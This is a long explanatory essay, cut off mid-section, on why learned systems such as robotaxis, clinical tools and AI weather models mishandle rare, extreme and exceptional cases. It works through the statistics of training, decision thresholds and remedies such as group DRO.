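# Why automated systems mishandle rare and extreme cases that people treat with special care

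## Rare, extreme, novel and exceptional cases

Software that learns from past examples now drives taxis, forecasts the weather, warns hospital staff about patients who may be getting worse and answers questions about symptoms. Much of it performs well on average but can still mishandle cases that a person would have treated with extra care, such as a flooded road, a record storm or a patient with one unusual fact in her history. Engineers and journalists often call all of these "edge cases", though they have different causes and probably need different remedies.

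On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, a driverless car belonging to the robotaxi company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Nobody was aboard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) recounts, and another empty Waymo car had got stuck in flood water elsewhere in the city earlier that month. A careful driver who suspected that the water was too deep would have stopped, or turned round, or at least waited to see someone else try it. (Plenty of human drivers do drive into floods, so this is a comparison with a careful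 person, not a typical one.)

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, describing the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow down but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. The sensors had therefore worked, at least partly. Waymo had also considered flooding two months earlier, when its post introducing a new driving simulator showed a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture (Waymo, 2026). But still water in a cul-de-sac differs greatly from moving water on a fast road, and a published simulation doesn't prove that the cars had learned anything from it.

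### Kinds of case

A *rare case* is a type of case that seldom occurs, either in the data or in use. It need not be dangerous or require a new response. Waymo's simulated scenes include a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. Few cars will ever meet one, but they should respond as they would to any other pedestrian. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone carrying a disco ball down the street. He thought that general-purpose vision software handles such oddities fairly well, and that situations that depend on human behaviour and require some reasoning are harder.

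A *high-stakes case* is one in which an error does far more harm than it would in an ordinary case. Such cases can be common. Red lights are everywhere in a city, and running one can kill someone. School buses are another example. Tech Brew notes that the industry doesn't count many robotaxi mishaps, including Waymo's trouble with school buses, as edge cases, because the situations are relatively common. Companies can collect as many examples of school buses as they like, so it is harder to excuse these mishaps by saying the situation is rare.

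In an *extreme case*, some measured quantity lies at or beyond the end of its usual range, as with a record temperature. Extreme cases are usually rare, but they also pose a separate difficulty. If the hottest day among a system's past examples reached 39°C, forecasting 41°C means applying a pattern beyond the range where anyone could check it, which statisticians call *extrapolation*. An extreme case can also be harmless, since even the mildest January night in a town's records may inconvenience nobody.

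A *novel case* is unlike anything in the training data, the past examples from which a system learned. Novelty therefore depends on the particular data, and something ordinary can be novel to a system. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving-car safety for about 30 years, describes how his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman also points out that a novel case can lie between familiar ones as well as far beyond them. For instance, a system that has learned from dry roads and wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp road as fully dry or fully wet. Ice or a flood lies well outside both groups, and the data may offer no basis for a response.

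Finally, an *exception* has a feature that makes a generally sound rule wrong for it. An adult with a mild fever can usually rest at home. If she is having chemotherapy, which can deplete the white blood cells that fight infection, the same fever may be the start of neutropenic sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, advises immediate referral to hospital for anyone with that suspected condition. Fevers are common and so is chemotherapy, and a large set of medical records will hold plenty of each. One fact changes what the other means. (Psychologists have a stock example in Paul Meehl's broken leg, the single fact that upsets an otherwise reliable prediction that a man will go to the cinema.)

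Combinations of features also explain why unusual cases are so common. Hugh Miller, in the Actuaries Institute's *The Unfortunate Preponderance of Edge Cases*, recalls a 1950s study in which none of about 4,000 US Air Force pilots fell in the average range on every body measurement. If a case has a 90% chance of looking ordinary on each of 20 independent measurements, its chance of looking ordinary on all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Most cases are therefore unusual in some way, but very few of these oddities matter, and a system that raised an alarm for every one would be useless.

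These kinds of cases overlap. The flood in San Antonio was rare and high-stakes, and it was an exception to the sound rule that a car should keep moving along its lane. Whether it was also novel depends on what Waymo's training data contained.

### Koopman's objection to "edge case"

In older engineering use, an edge case was an extreme value or boundary condition, such as the largest number a program could accept. In the self-driving industry, the term came to mean something rare or unusual. Koopman objects when people infer from this that a rare failure matters little for safety. He complains that companies use the term to dismiss embarrassing news stories.

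When two failures do equal harm, the rarer one is the smaller problem, but failures seldom do equal harm. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of both how often harm occurs and how bad it is, so a very rare event such as a reactor meltdown can still carry a large risk. Koopman compares a severe crash to a lottery jackpot in reverse. A sample of a million tickets will almost certainly contain no grand prize, so anyone who learned about the lottery from that sample would miss its most important outcome.

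His other reason concerns how many kinds of rare event there are. Koopman (2018) illustrated it with invented figures. Suppose a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs about once in 100 million miles, so the engineers see each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs about once in 100 billion miles. The car's overall rate of surprises is the same, but the test reveals only about 1% of the kinds. After the engineers fix all of those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is almost no improvement.

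Nobody has shown that real roads resemble the 100,000-kind example, and Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", which means that very many rare events together make up a large share of the total. Still, the example shows that events can each be very unlikely without being unimportant.

Koopman's replacement definition is harder to accept. He proposes that an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world, and that any mistake an autonomous vehicle makes without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. This is useful in practice because it stops a company from arguing that an event was rare enough to forgive. But it also makes missing data the cause of every such mistake by definition, so no one can ask whether it caused a particular one. Koopman mentions that further training sometimes fails to fix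 a known problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. The San Antonio car also fits the definition poorly, since it had detected the water. It seems better to distinguish between rare, extreme, novel and exceptional cases, and to investigate the cause of a failure instead of settling it by definition.

### Special care

When people meet a dangerous or strange case, they tend to change their behaviour in one or more of four ways, which we can call *special care* as a group.

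People act on weaker evidence when missing a rare case would do serious harm. NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, covers when doctors should send a patient for urgent cancer tests. Few recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a chance of cancer below 5%. NICE explains that the group that wrote the new one settled on 3%, with some exceptions, to catch more cancers early. Among patients at that threshold, 97 in every 100 do not have cancer. A textbook rule gives a rough sense of the trade-off. Under this rule, a doctor refers a patient whenever the chance of cancer times the harm of missing it exceeds the chance of no cancer times the harm of a needless referral. This gives a threshold of 3% if a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as a needless referral (0.97 divided by 0.03). That ratio comes from the textbook rule, not from NICE, whose group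 weighed the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of referring more people.

People inquire further when a situation seems unusual. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and might have driven between them. But something seemed wrong, so he slowed down and looked again. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see.

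*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and he arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the suggested replacements included bromide. The answer said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The doctors presume, without having tested it, that a medical professional would have asked. Their single query to a model that is now very old illustrates how a chatbot can fail to ask this question, but not how often chatbots do so.

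One way to handle a rare case is to refer it to someone else. A family doctor who suspects neutropenic sepsis sends the patient to hospital, and a robotaxi with low confidence in its reading of a scene can call a remote assistant, a person who looks at the camera images and advises. Referral depends on the car detecting that it needs help and on the helper getting it right. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A robotaxi sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether there was a school bus with active signals in view. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past a stopped bus with its red lights on and its stop signs out. Three human drivers had also passed the bus.

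People also sometimes suspend the usual rule. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops, waits until the way is clear and goes. If a construction worker is holding the sign on a pole, the driver waits until the worker turns it to "slow". Koopman points out that any decent set of training data will include a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, but the right action depends on how they go together. Similarly, doctors often wait for tests to identify an infection before they choose an antibiotic, but NICE's *Key priorities for implementation* for neutropenic sepsis call for antibiotics immediately.

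An automated system can take some of the special care a case needs but not all of it. The National Academies recommend that when a self-driving car detects something unfamiliar, it should "hedge its bets", for instance by slowing down and leaving more space. The car in San Antonio slowed down. That might have been enough for a strange object at the roadside, but for deep water the car also needed to suspend the rule of continuing along its lane.

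### How a system learns from examples

In the most familiar method, supervised learning, engineers collect *training data*, which consists of many past examples, each paired with the right answer, called a label. A photograph might be labeled "pedestrian", or a patient's test results might be labeled with whether she later needed intensive care. The program contains adjustable numbers, millions or billions of them in a modern neural network. Training changes these numbers step by step to reduce the *loss*, a score of how wrong the program's predictions are, averaged over the examples. Danger doesn't affect training unless someone builds it into the labels or the loss. Chatbots first learn to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text, where the text itself supplies the right answer, and then go through further training for particular tasks.

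A model with a small loss on its training data may still predict poorly on other data, so engineers hold back some examples as a *test set* and measure performance on those. These examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so a kind of case that is missing from the training data is likely to be missing from the test set too.

A *miss* is a dangerous case that the system treats as safe, and a *false alarm* is a safe case that it treats as dangerous. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 stretches of road, 10 of them flooded. One system raises 12 alarms, 6 of them correct, so it has 4 misses and 6 false alarms. Another system never raises an alarm, so it has 10 misses. Both are right on 990 stretches, so their accuracy is the same 99% even though they make different errors.

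Many systems produce a probability instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the probability at which to act, as NICE did with its 3%. That threshold makes sense only if the system has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the road stretches it gives a 10% chance of deep water, about one in ten should have it. A system can be well calibrated across all roads together and still be badly calibrated for a small group of them, such as low crossings after a storm, because ordinary roads make up most of the total.

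Systems also cannot easily detect when a case is unlike their training data. The National Academies warn against trusting a learned model on inputs that its training data does not cover, but concede that coverage is hard to define. A camera image contains so many values that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so distance from past examples is not a clear sign that a case is novel.

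### Estimate, weigh, notice

In these terms, the San Antonio car's behavior has at least three possible explanations. Its software may have underestimated the chance that the water was impassable. Or the estimate may have been reasonable, but the software gave too little weight to losing the car compared with the drawbacks of stopping on a 40 mph road, where a stationary vehicle is itself a hazard. The defect appeared on faster roads, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Or the software may have treated the water as one more thing to slow down for, like a pothole, without marking it as an exception to the usual rule.

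The recall report gives no cause, and Waymo's repairs do not show which of the three explanations is correct. The company's interim remedy kept cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, which would help under any of them. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported in September 2026 that service had returned to the city. By then, the company had changed its weather alerts, its detection of flood water and the way its cars adjust their route.

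The accounts call for different repairs, so engineers need to work out which one explains a given failure, whether it happens on the road, in a hospital or in a weather forecast. If the system estimated the danger wrongly, it may need more or better data about dangerous cases. If the estimate was sound but the system weighed the danger wrongly, more data will do little, and the engineers have to change the loss or the threshold for action. If the system did not notice that the case was special, it needs some way to recognise the fact that overturns the rule, or to hand the case to someone who can.

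## How training on averages discounts rare cases

Training usually aims to reduce the average loss. If there are n examples, and ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i when the program's adjustable numbers have the values θ, the average loss is

L(θ) = (ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)) / n

Every example has the same weight, so a kind of case matters in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose flooded roads make up 0.1% of the examples. Then

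L = 0.999 × (average loss on other roads) + 0.001 × (average loss on flooded roads)

If flooded roads make up 0.1% of the training examples and the system does equally well on them and on ordinary roads, they contribute 0.1% of the total loss. If their loss is ten times as large, they contribute about 1%, and at a hundred times about 9%. Large errors on rare cases therefore raise the average, but small gains on common cases can outweigh them. If the loss starts at 0.1 on every kind of road, a change that cuts it by 1% on ordinary roads and makes it ten times worse on flooded ones still lowers the average slightly, to 0.0999, so training pushes the system towards that change.

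That trade-off arises only when the program can't get everything right. Large neural networks often get all their training data right but may still fail on new rare cases. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 celebrity photos, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training photos correctly in every combination of hair colour and gender. On new photos it was right 94.8% of the time overall, but only 41.1% of the time in its worst combination.

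Rarity is probably only part of the explanation, since 1,387 photos is a fair number to learn from. Most blond people in the data were women, so a network could use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour, and this shortcut fails for blond men.

### Poor estimates and poor decisions

Suppose a car's software estimates a 5% chance that a road is impassable, and the car drives on. If half of the roads given this estimate turn out to be impassable, the estimate is too low, possibly because it was based on too few examples. If one in twenty is impassable, the estimate is accurate, but driving on may still be a mistake because the decision rule may not account for the harm each kind of error would cause.

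Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous. Acting on a safe case has the cost of a false alarm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × (cost of false alarm). Doing nothing about a dangerous case has the cost of a miss, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × (cost of miss). Acting is cheaper when

p > (cost of false alarm) / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a risk of 1/101, or just under 1%. At a 5% risk, the expected harm of doing nothing equals that of 5 false alarms, while the expected harm of acting equals that of 0.95. A system that acts only above 50% does nothing. That threshold would be right if both errors were equally harmful, and anyone who judges a system by its accuracy assumes they are. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general rule for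 any number of possible answers, which is to choose the one with the lowest expected harm.

By the same rule, NICE's 3% threshold for suspected cancer implied that a missed cancer was about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the rule to a single patient's choice. A man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The rule assumes that correct decisions are harmless, which is rarely true in medicine, where even necessary treatment can do harm. An older medical version, which *The threshold model revisited* restates, therefore gives a separate value to each combination of treated or untreated and ill or well. The simpler rule still works if the harm of a miss is defined as the benefit an ill person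 loses by going untreated.

Lowering a threshold requires no new data, but it causes more false alarms and makes high-stakes decisions depend on small probabilities, which are hard to estimate from few examples. With a threshold near 1%, for instance, the system has to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. Among 200 similar past cases, a 0.5% risk would produce about one dangerous case and a 2% risk about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

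Engineers can also account for the greater harm of missing a danger by changing the training data, and Elkan proves how far to change the proportion of safe examples. If they keep every dangerous example but only one safe example in 100, the odds of danger in the data rise a hundredfold. A true risk of 1 in 101 then looks like 50%, and the usual threshold gives the right decision. They shouldn't also lower the threshold, because that would count the greater harm twice, and the system would sound the alarm at a true risk of about 0.01%.

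### The long tail

Even a large training set can miss many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being the next case. Together they make up 1% of cases. A million training examples will contain each kind once on average, but the chance that a particular kind never appears is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. So about 3,700 kinds are absent, and about another 3,700 appear only once. The absent kinds make up about 0.37% of future cases, or one in every 270.

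Ten times more data nearly solves this problem. With ten million examples, the chance that a given kind is absent drops to about 0.005%, and on average fewer than one of the 10,000 kinds is missing.

But that result depends on every kind being equally rare. Suppose instead that half of the 1% comes from 5,000 kinds, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and the other half from 5 million kinds, each with a one-in-a-billion chance. The table gives the share of future cases that would belong to a kind the system has never seen.

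| Training examples | All kinds one in a million | Half the share from one-in-a-billion kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.37% | 0.68% |
| 10 million | under 0.0001% | 0.50% |
| 100 million | almost zero | 0.45% |
| 1 billion | almost zero | 0.18% |

In the uneven tail, the first tenfold increase in data reduces the unseen share by about a quarter, and the next reduces what is left by less than a tenth.

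Nobody knows the true probabilities on real roads or in real hospitals. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gets round this by using only counts:

unseen share ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of examples)

In the equal tail, a million examples contain about 3,679 kinds exactly once. Dividing 3,679 by a million gives 0.37%, the correct unseen share. The method works because the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by the number of examples n, is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all kinds, where p is the probability of each kind. The expected unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)^n, which is almost the same when p is small.

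The estimate also helps show whether more data is covering the rare cases. In the uneven tail, the number of kinds seen only once rises from about 6,800 in a million examples to about 49,500 in ten million. If that number grows nearly as fast as the data, most of the tail is still unseen.

The estimate depends on how someone sorts cases into kinds, and if the distinctions are very fine, every case becomes its own kind. It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and it does not account for how dangerous each kind is. An unseen kind does not always lead to an error, because the system may recognise it as a variant of something familiar.

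### Giving rare examples more weight

When rare kinds of cases do appear in the data, the simplest remedy is *oversampling*, which means drawing them more often during training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (*The Group Robustness is in the Details*, 2024) describe a common procedure that picks a category at random, with equal chances for all, and then picks an example from it. Engineers can instead throw away examples of the common categories until all categories are the same size.

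*Class weights* leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss on rare categories. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which trains language models to extract information from what patients say, starts from a weight of 1 divided by the number of times that an example's rarest category occurs. Under this formula, an example whose rarest category occurs 10 times would get 100 times the weight of one whose rarest category occurs 1,000 times, though the system uses a smoothed version. Multiplying an example's loss by ten has the same effect on average as drawing it ten times as often, and neither adds new information about rare cases.

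The effect of weights can also fade as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photos of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test photos the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights. A language model learning to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly.

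Once a network fits every training example, its loss on each one is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by 256 has little effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later worked out the mathematics of how weighting loses its effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect with L2 regularization, which makes a perfect fit harder by penalizing large values of the network's adjustable numbers. But the strength of the effect then depended on the size of the penalty, and they saw no principled way to choose that size.

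Another approach changes what training tries to minimise. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, sorts the training data into m groups, with average losses L₁ to Lₘ, and chooses θ to

minimise max{L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)}

At each step, the training program measures each group's loss, shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the weighted loss. A group that makes up 0.1% of the data can then have the most influence on training for as long as its loss is the highest.

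Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on hair colour and two other tasks. One was telling waterbirds from landbirds, where few training photos showed a waterbird against a land background. The other was judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the group on which the model was least accurate.

| Task | Smallest group in the training data | Average loss | Group DRO, usual settings | Group DRO, stopped early |
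|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 56 of 4,795 | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 1,521 of 206,175 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, group DRO didn't help with hair colour and barely helped with sentence pairs, for the same reason that the effect of Byrd and Lipton's weights faded. The networks had already fitted every group, so even the worst training loss was close to zero. Stopping training early prevented this, but it lowered group DRO's average accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for birds, 2.9 for hair colour and 0.6 for sentence pairs. Stopping early without group DRO lowered accuracy in the worst group to 6.7% for birds and 25.0% for hair colour, because a network that could no longer fit every example misclassified the rare group first.

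Group DRO needs someone to name the groups in advance. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, a measure that comes from finance, avoids this by minimising the average of the worst share α of the losses:

CVaR(θ) = average of the αn largest values among ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓₙ(θ)

With 1,000 examples and α = 1%, CVaR concentrates training on the ten examples with the highest current losses. This limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least 1% of the data, including groups nobody has thought of. Protecting a group of 0.1% would require α = 0.1%, which leaves about five photos in the bird data. Some of the worst losses will also come from examples with wrong labels, which training then emphasizes. When a network fits every training example, even the worst losses are tiny, so CVaR has the same weakness as group DRO.

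### Results with pretrained models

Many systems now start from a *pretrained* model, which has already learned from a large general collection of images or text. Engineers then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller collection for their own task. Pretraining may teach the model about rare cases that the smaller collection lacks, but fine-tuning can still make the model worse at handling them.

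LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for longer than usual. In classifying hair colour and detecting toxic comments, both oversampling and class weights helped the worst group at first, but its accuracy then collapsed to no better than without either method. They attribute the collapse to the constant repetition of a few rare examples, which the model memorises. Stopping training early, at the right time, seems to reduce the problem. Discarding common examples worked better for hair colour but did harm in the bird data, where it also removed many of the few photos of landbirds over water.

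*LIFT+* (2025) found that fine-tuning all of a pretrained model's parameters improved accuracy on common categories but severely reduced it on rare ones, even with a loss function that balanced the categories. It recommends fine-tuning only a small part of the model.

A network may have learned more than its answers suggest. Some engineers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which turns detected features into an answer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why this helps rare groups. They found that retraining helped mainly when the new data balanced the groups better, and brought no improvement when the balance was unchanged. Their experiments did not support their first hypothesis, that the benefit came from how networks arrange their internal features. Where retraining helped, the network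 could already detect the relevant features but gave them the wrong weight, so it didn't need a vast new supply of rare examples.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually improved average accuracy across groups. In one artificial test, it raised accuracy on a rare group from almost zero to about 50%, but accuracy on the common groups fell.

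Group DRO has worked less well on language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four of Meta's older Llama models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and medical staff. The training set had 930 labels for giving information and only 26 for asking about social circumstances that affect health. Standard group DRO made the three smaller models worse, by an average of 1.9 points out of 100 on the main labels. Their own version gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult over time, limits that weight, and never reduces the weight of easy groups. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning at all four sizes, but by only about one point on average.

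*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to mathematics problems and found larger gains. The training program automatically grouped the problems by how often the model was currently getting them right. For models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose by about 10% in relative terms. Because the groups are defined by difficulty, the result provides little evidence about rare problems as such, but it shows that nobody has to label the groups by hand.

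### Will more data cover the tail?

These remedies all make better use of the rare examples engineers already have. Some people hope, more ambitiously, that larger models, broader pretraining and artificial examples will eventually cover the whole tail of rare cases.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the problem is harder than an ordinary imbalance between common and rare categories. Driving scenes involve a huge number of variables, and dangerous events are so rare that most data contain very little information about them. Common cases often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, they say, whereas existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The data also become scarcer as the cars become safer. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint with the same title, estimated that a self-driving car as safe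 as a human driver would have to travel about 100 million miles, on average, to produce one fatal crash to learn from.

Liu and Feng's mathematical argument concerns the individual steps of training. At each step, the program calculates how each example in a batch would change its parameters, θ, and averages the results. If only one example in a million is dangerous, and ordinary examples have no useful effect on average, the ordinary ones add almost nothing but noise. Under their assumptions, the variance of the average change is then at least a million times what it would be if the program ignored the ordinary examples. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, so an event that is ten times rarer brings at least ten times the variance.

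The argument's weak point is its assumption that ordinary examples provide no useful information about dangerous ones. Liu and Feng say this assumption suits one task they have worked on, training simulated cars to drive aggressively in order to test another car, and that it need not hold exactly. It seems clearly false for recognising a person in a strange costume, since thousands of ordinary pedestrians show what people look like and how they move. The case for scale depends on this kind of transfer from the familiar to the unfamiliar. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in less than 100 hours, without seeing most of what can go wrong. They list large language and vision models as one promising solution, though they warn that such models can produce false information.

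Some experiments support this hope. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally did better on the worst group, but only when the training also balanced the categories properly. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares a small and a large version of CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions. Both were trained with group DRO. In classifying birds, accuracy in the worst group was 75.1% for the small version and 90.8% for the large one. In classifying hair colour, it was 84.1% for the small version and 88.3% for the large one.

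Using a larger model helped less reliably without that extra training. When researchers gave CLIP only written descriptions of the groups, such as a waterbird on land, the large version did better than the small one on hair colour but worse on birds, where its accuracy in the worst group was 25.4%, compared with 46.4% for the small version. Pretraining data is also imbalanced, and *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) argues that earlier methods overlooked how this imbalance carries over into later tasks. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) had already questioned the advice to "just collect more data", after finding that discarding common examples could match more complicated methods.

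Engineers can use artificial examples to make a one-in-a-billion event as common in the training data as they like. These examples are most useful for dangers that someone has imagined or that a generating program can produce from what it has learned, but the worst rare events may be of neither kind. Waymo had simulated a flooded street before its car drove into the San Antonio flood. Liu and Feng add that many methods for generating dangerous scenes handle only short episodes with few moving objects.

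Koopman thinks the self-driving industry has learned, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that it can't cover all the rare events by collecting more data. He regards companies' reliance on remote assistants as an unspoken admission of this. But he also says that safety never required handling every rare event, only enough of them that people would accept the remaining risk. He expects that to take at least another decade, if it happens at all. This is one expert's forecast, and robotaxis are already carrying passengers although the work on rare events is unfinished.

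Scale will probably help most with rare cases made of familiar parts and least with those that require an unfamiliar response. More data won't help a system that already has good estimates but uses a threshold of 50%. The cases in the experiments aren't rare enough to show how far scale can help. Blond men are about one in 117 of the celebrity photos, and the rarest label in the patient messages is about 160 times less common than the most frequent one. Both figures are well within the thousandfold range that Liu and Feng think existing methods can handle, and far from one in a million.

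## Why forecasts fall short of record events

A forecast can get the day and place right but still underestimate the heat, wind or rain. Weather offers unusually good evidence about extreme cases because forecasters have decades of worldwide records and can run two very different kinds of model on the same day. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture will move. An AI weather model has learned how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another from about 40 years of past weather. It needs much less computing power than a physics-based model and is now often more accurate on average.

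AI forecasts of extreme days still tend to be too mild, for at least two reasons that are easy to confuse. First, any forecaster with incomplete information, however good, makes predictions that lean toward the mean. Second, the models fail to extrapolate beyond the range of their training data.

### The pull toward the mean

Engineers often train weather models to minimise squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. Suppose that, given everything the system knows, tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C. A forecast of 40°C has an average squared error of 50, because it is exactly right half the time and 10°C off the other half. A forecast of 35°C has an average of 25, the lowest possible. Training therefore favours the mean of the possible outcomes, even in this example, where 35°C will never happen.

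The size of the effect depends on how predictable the weather is. Let Y be the temperature, with mean m, and let F be the best forecast, the average of Y given everything the system knows. Then Y = F + E, where E is the part that the system could not have predicted. Assume that F and E are independent and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let R² be the share of the variance in temperature that the forecast accounts for, so that Var(F) = R² × Var(Y). The covariance of F and Y, which measures how far they vary together, is then

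Cov(F, Y) = Cov(F, F + E) = Var(F) = R² × Var(Y)

For jointly normal quantities, the average of F among cases with outcome y is m + (y − m) × Cov(F, Y) / Var(Y). Substituting the covariance gives

average forecast when the outcome is y = m + R²(y − m)

If the mean is 25°C and R² is 0.8, the average forecast for days that reach 40°C is 25 + 0.8 × 15, or 37°C.

This 3° shortfall is not in itself a defect. When the forecast is 37°C, the temperature averages 37°C, and a single-number forecast can do no better. On most days that reach 40°C, the predictable part of the weather was hot and the unpredictable part made it hotter. Selecting those days afterwards therefore selects forecasts that were too low by chance. Raising every 37°C forecast to 40°C would make those forecasts 3° too high on average.

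Someone may mistake a forecast of 37°C for the highest temperature possible. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5°C, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of about 2.2°C, and a forecast of 37°C leaves a 9% chance of 40°C or more. A city that would open cooling centres once the chance of 40°C or more reaches 5% should therefore open them. The forecaster can help by giving that probability as well as the mean, without exaggerating the forecast.

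### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasters after disasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter, though the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) shows the problems with scoring forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred.

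A simulation generated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster used all of that information perfectly, another always forecast the overall average, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
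| Perfect use of the information | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Testing forecasts only on disasters that happened leaves out false alarms. A forecaster who constantly predicts disaster therefore scores best on such a test, despite being by far the worst forecaster overall.

Exaggeration can also be too small to notice in an overall score. In the temperature example, suppose that a forecaster increases every forecast's distance from 25°C by 12%, which makes the forecasts vary as widely as the temperatures. The average forecast for 40°C days rises from 37°C to 38.4°C, while the typical error over all days rises only from 2.24°C to 2.30°C. Training tunes an AI model to predict the mean. A physics-based model isn't tuned this way, so it might do better on records for this reason alone, without containing any more information about them.

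### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared physics-based and AI models on a very large number of weather records. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, on a quarter-degree grid. For each of 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, nearly the same period as the AI models' training data. Any value beyond these in the test year counted as a record.

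The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures tested that year was a heat record, so heat records barely affect the overall score.

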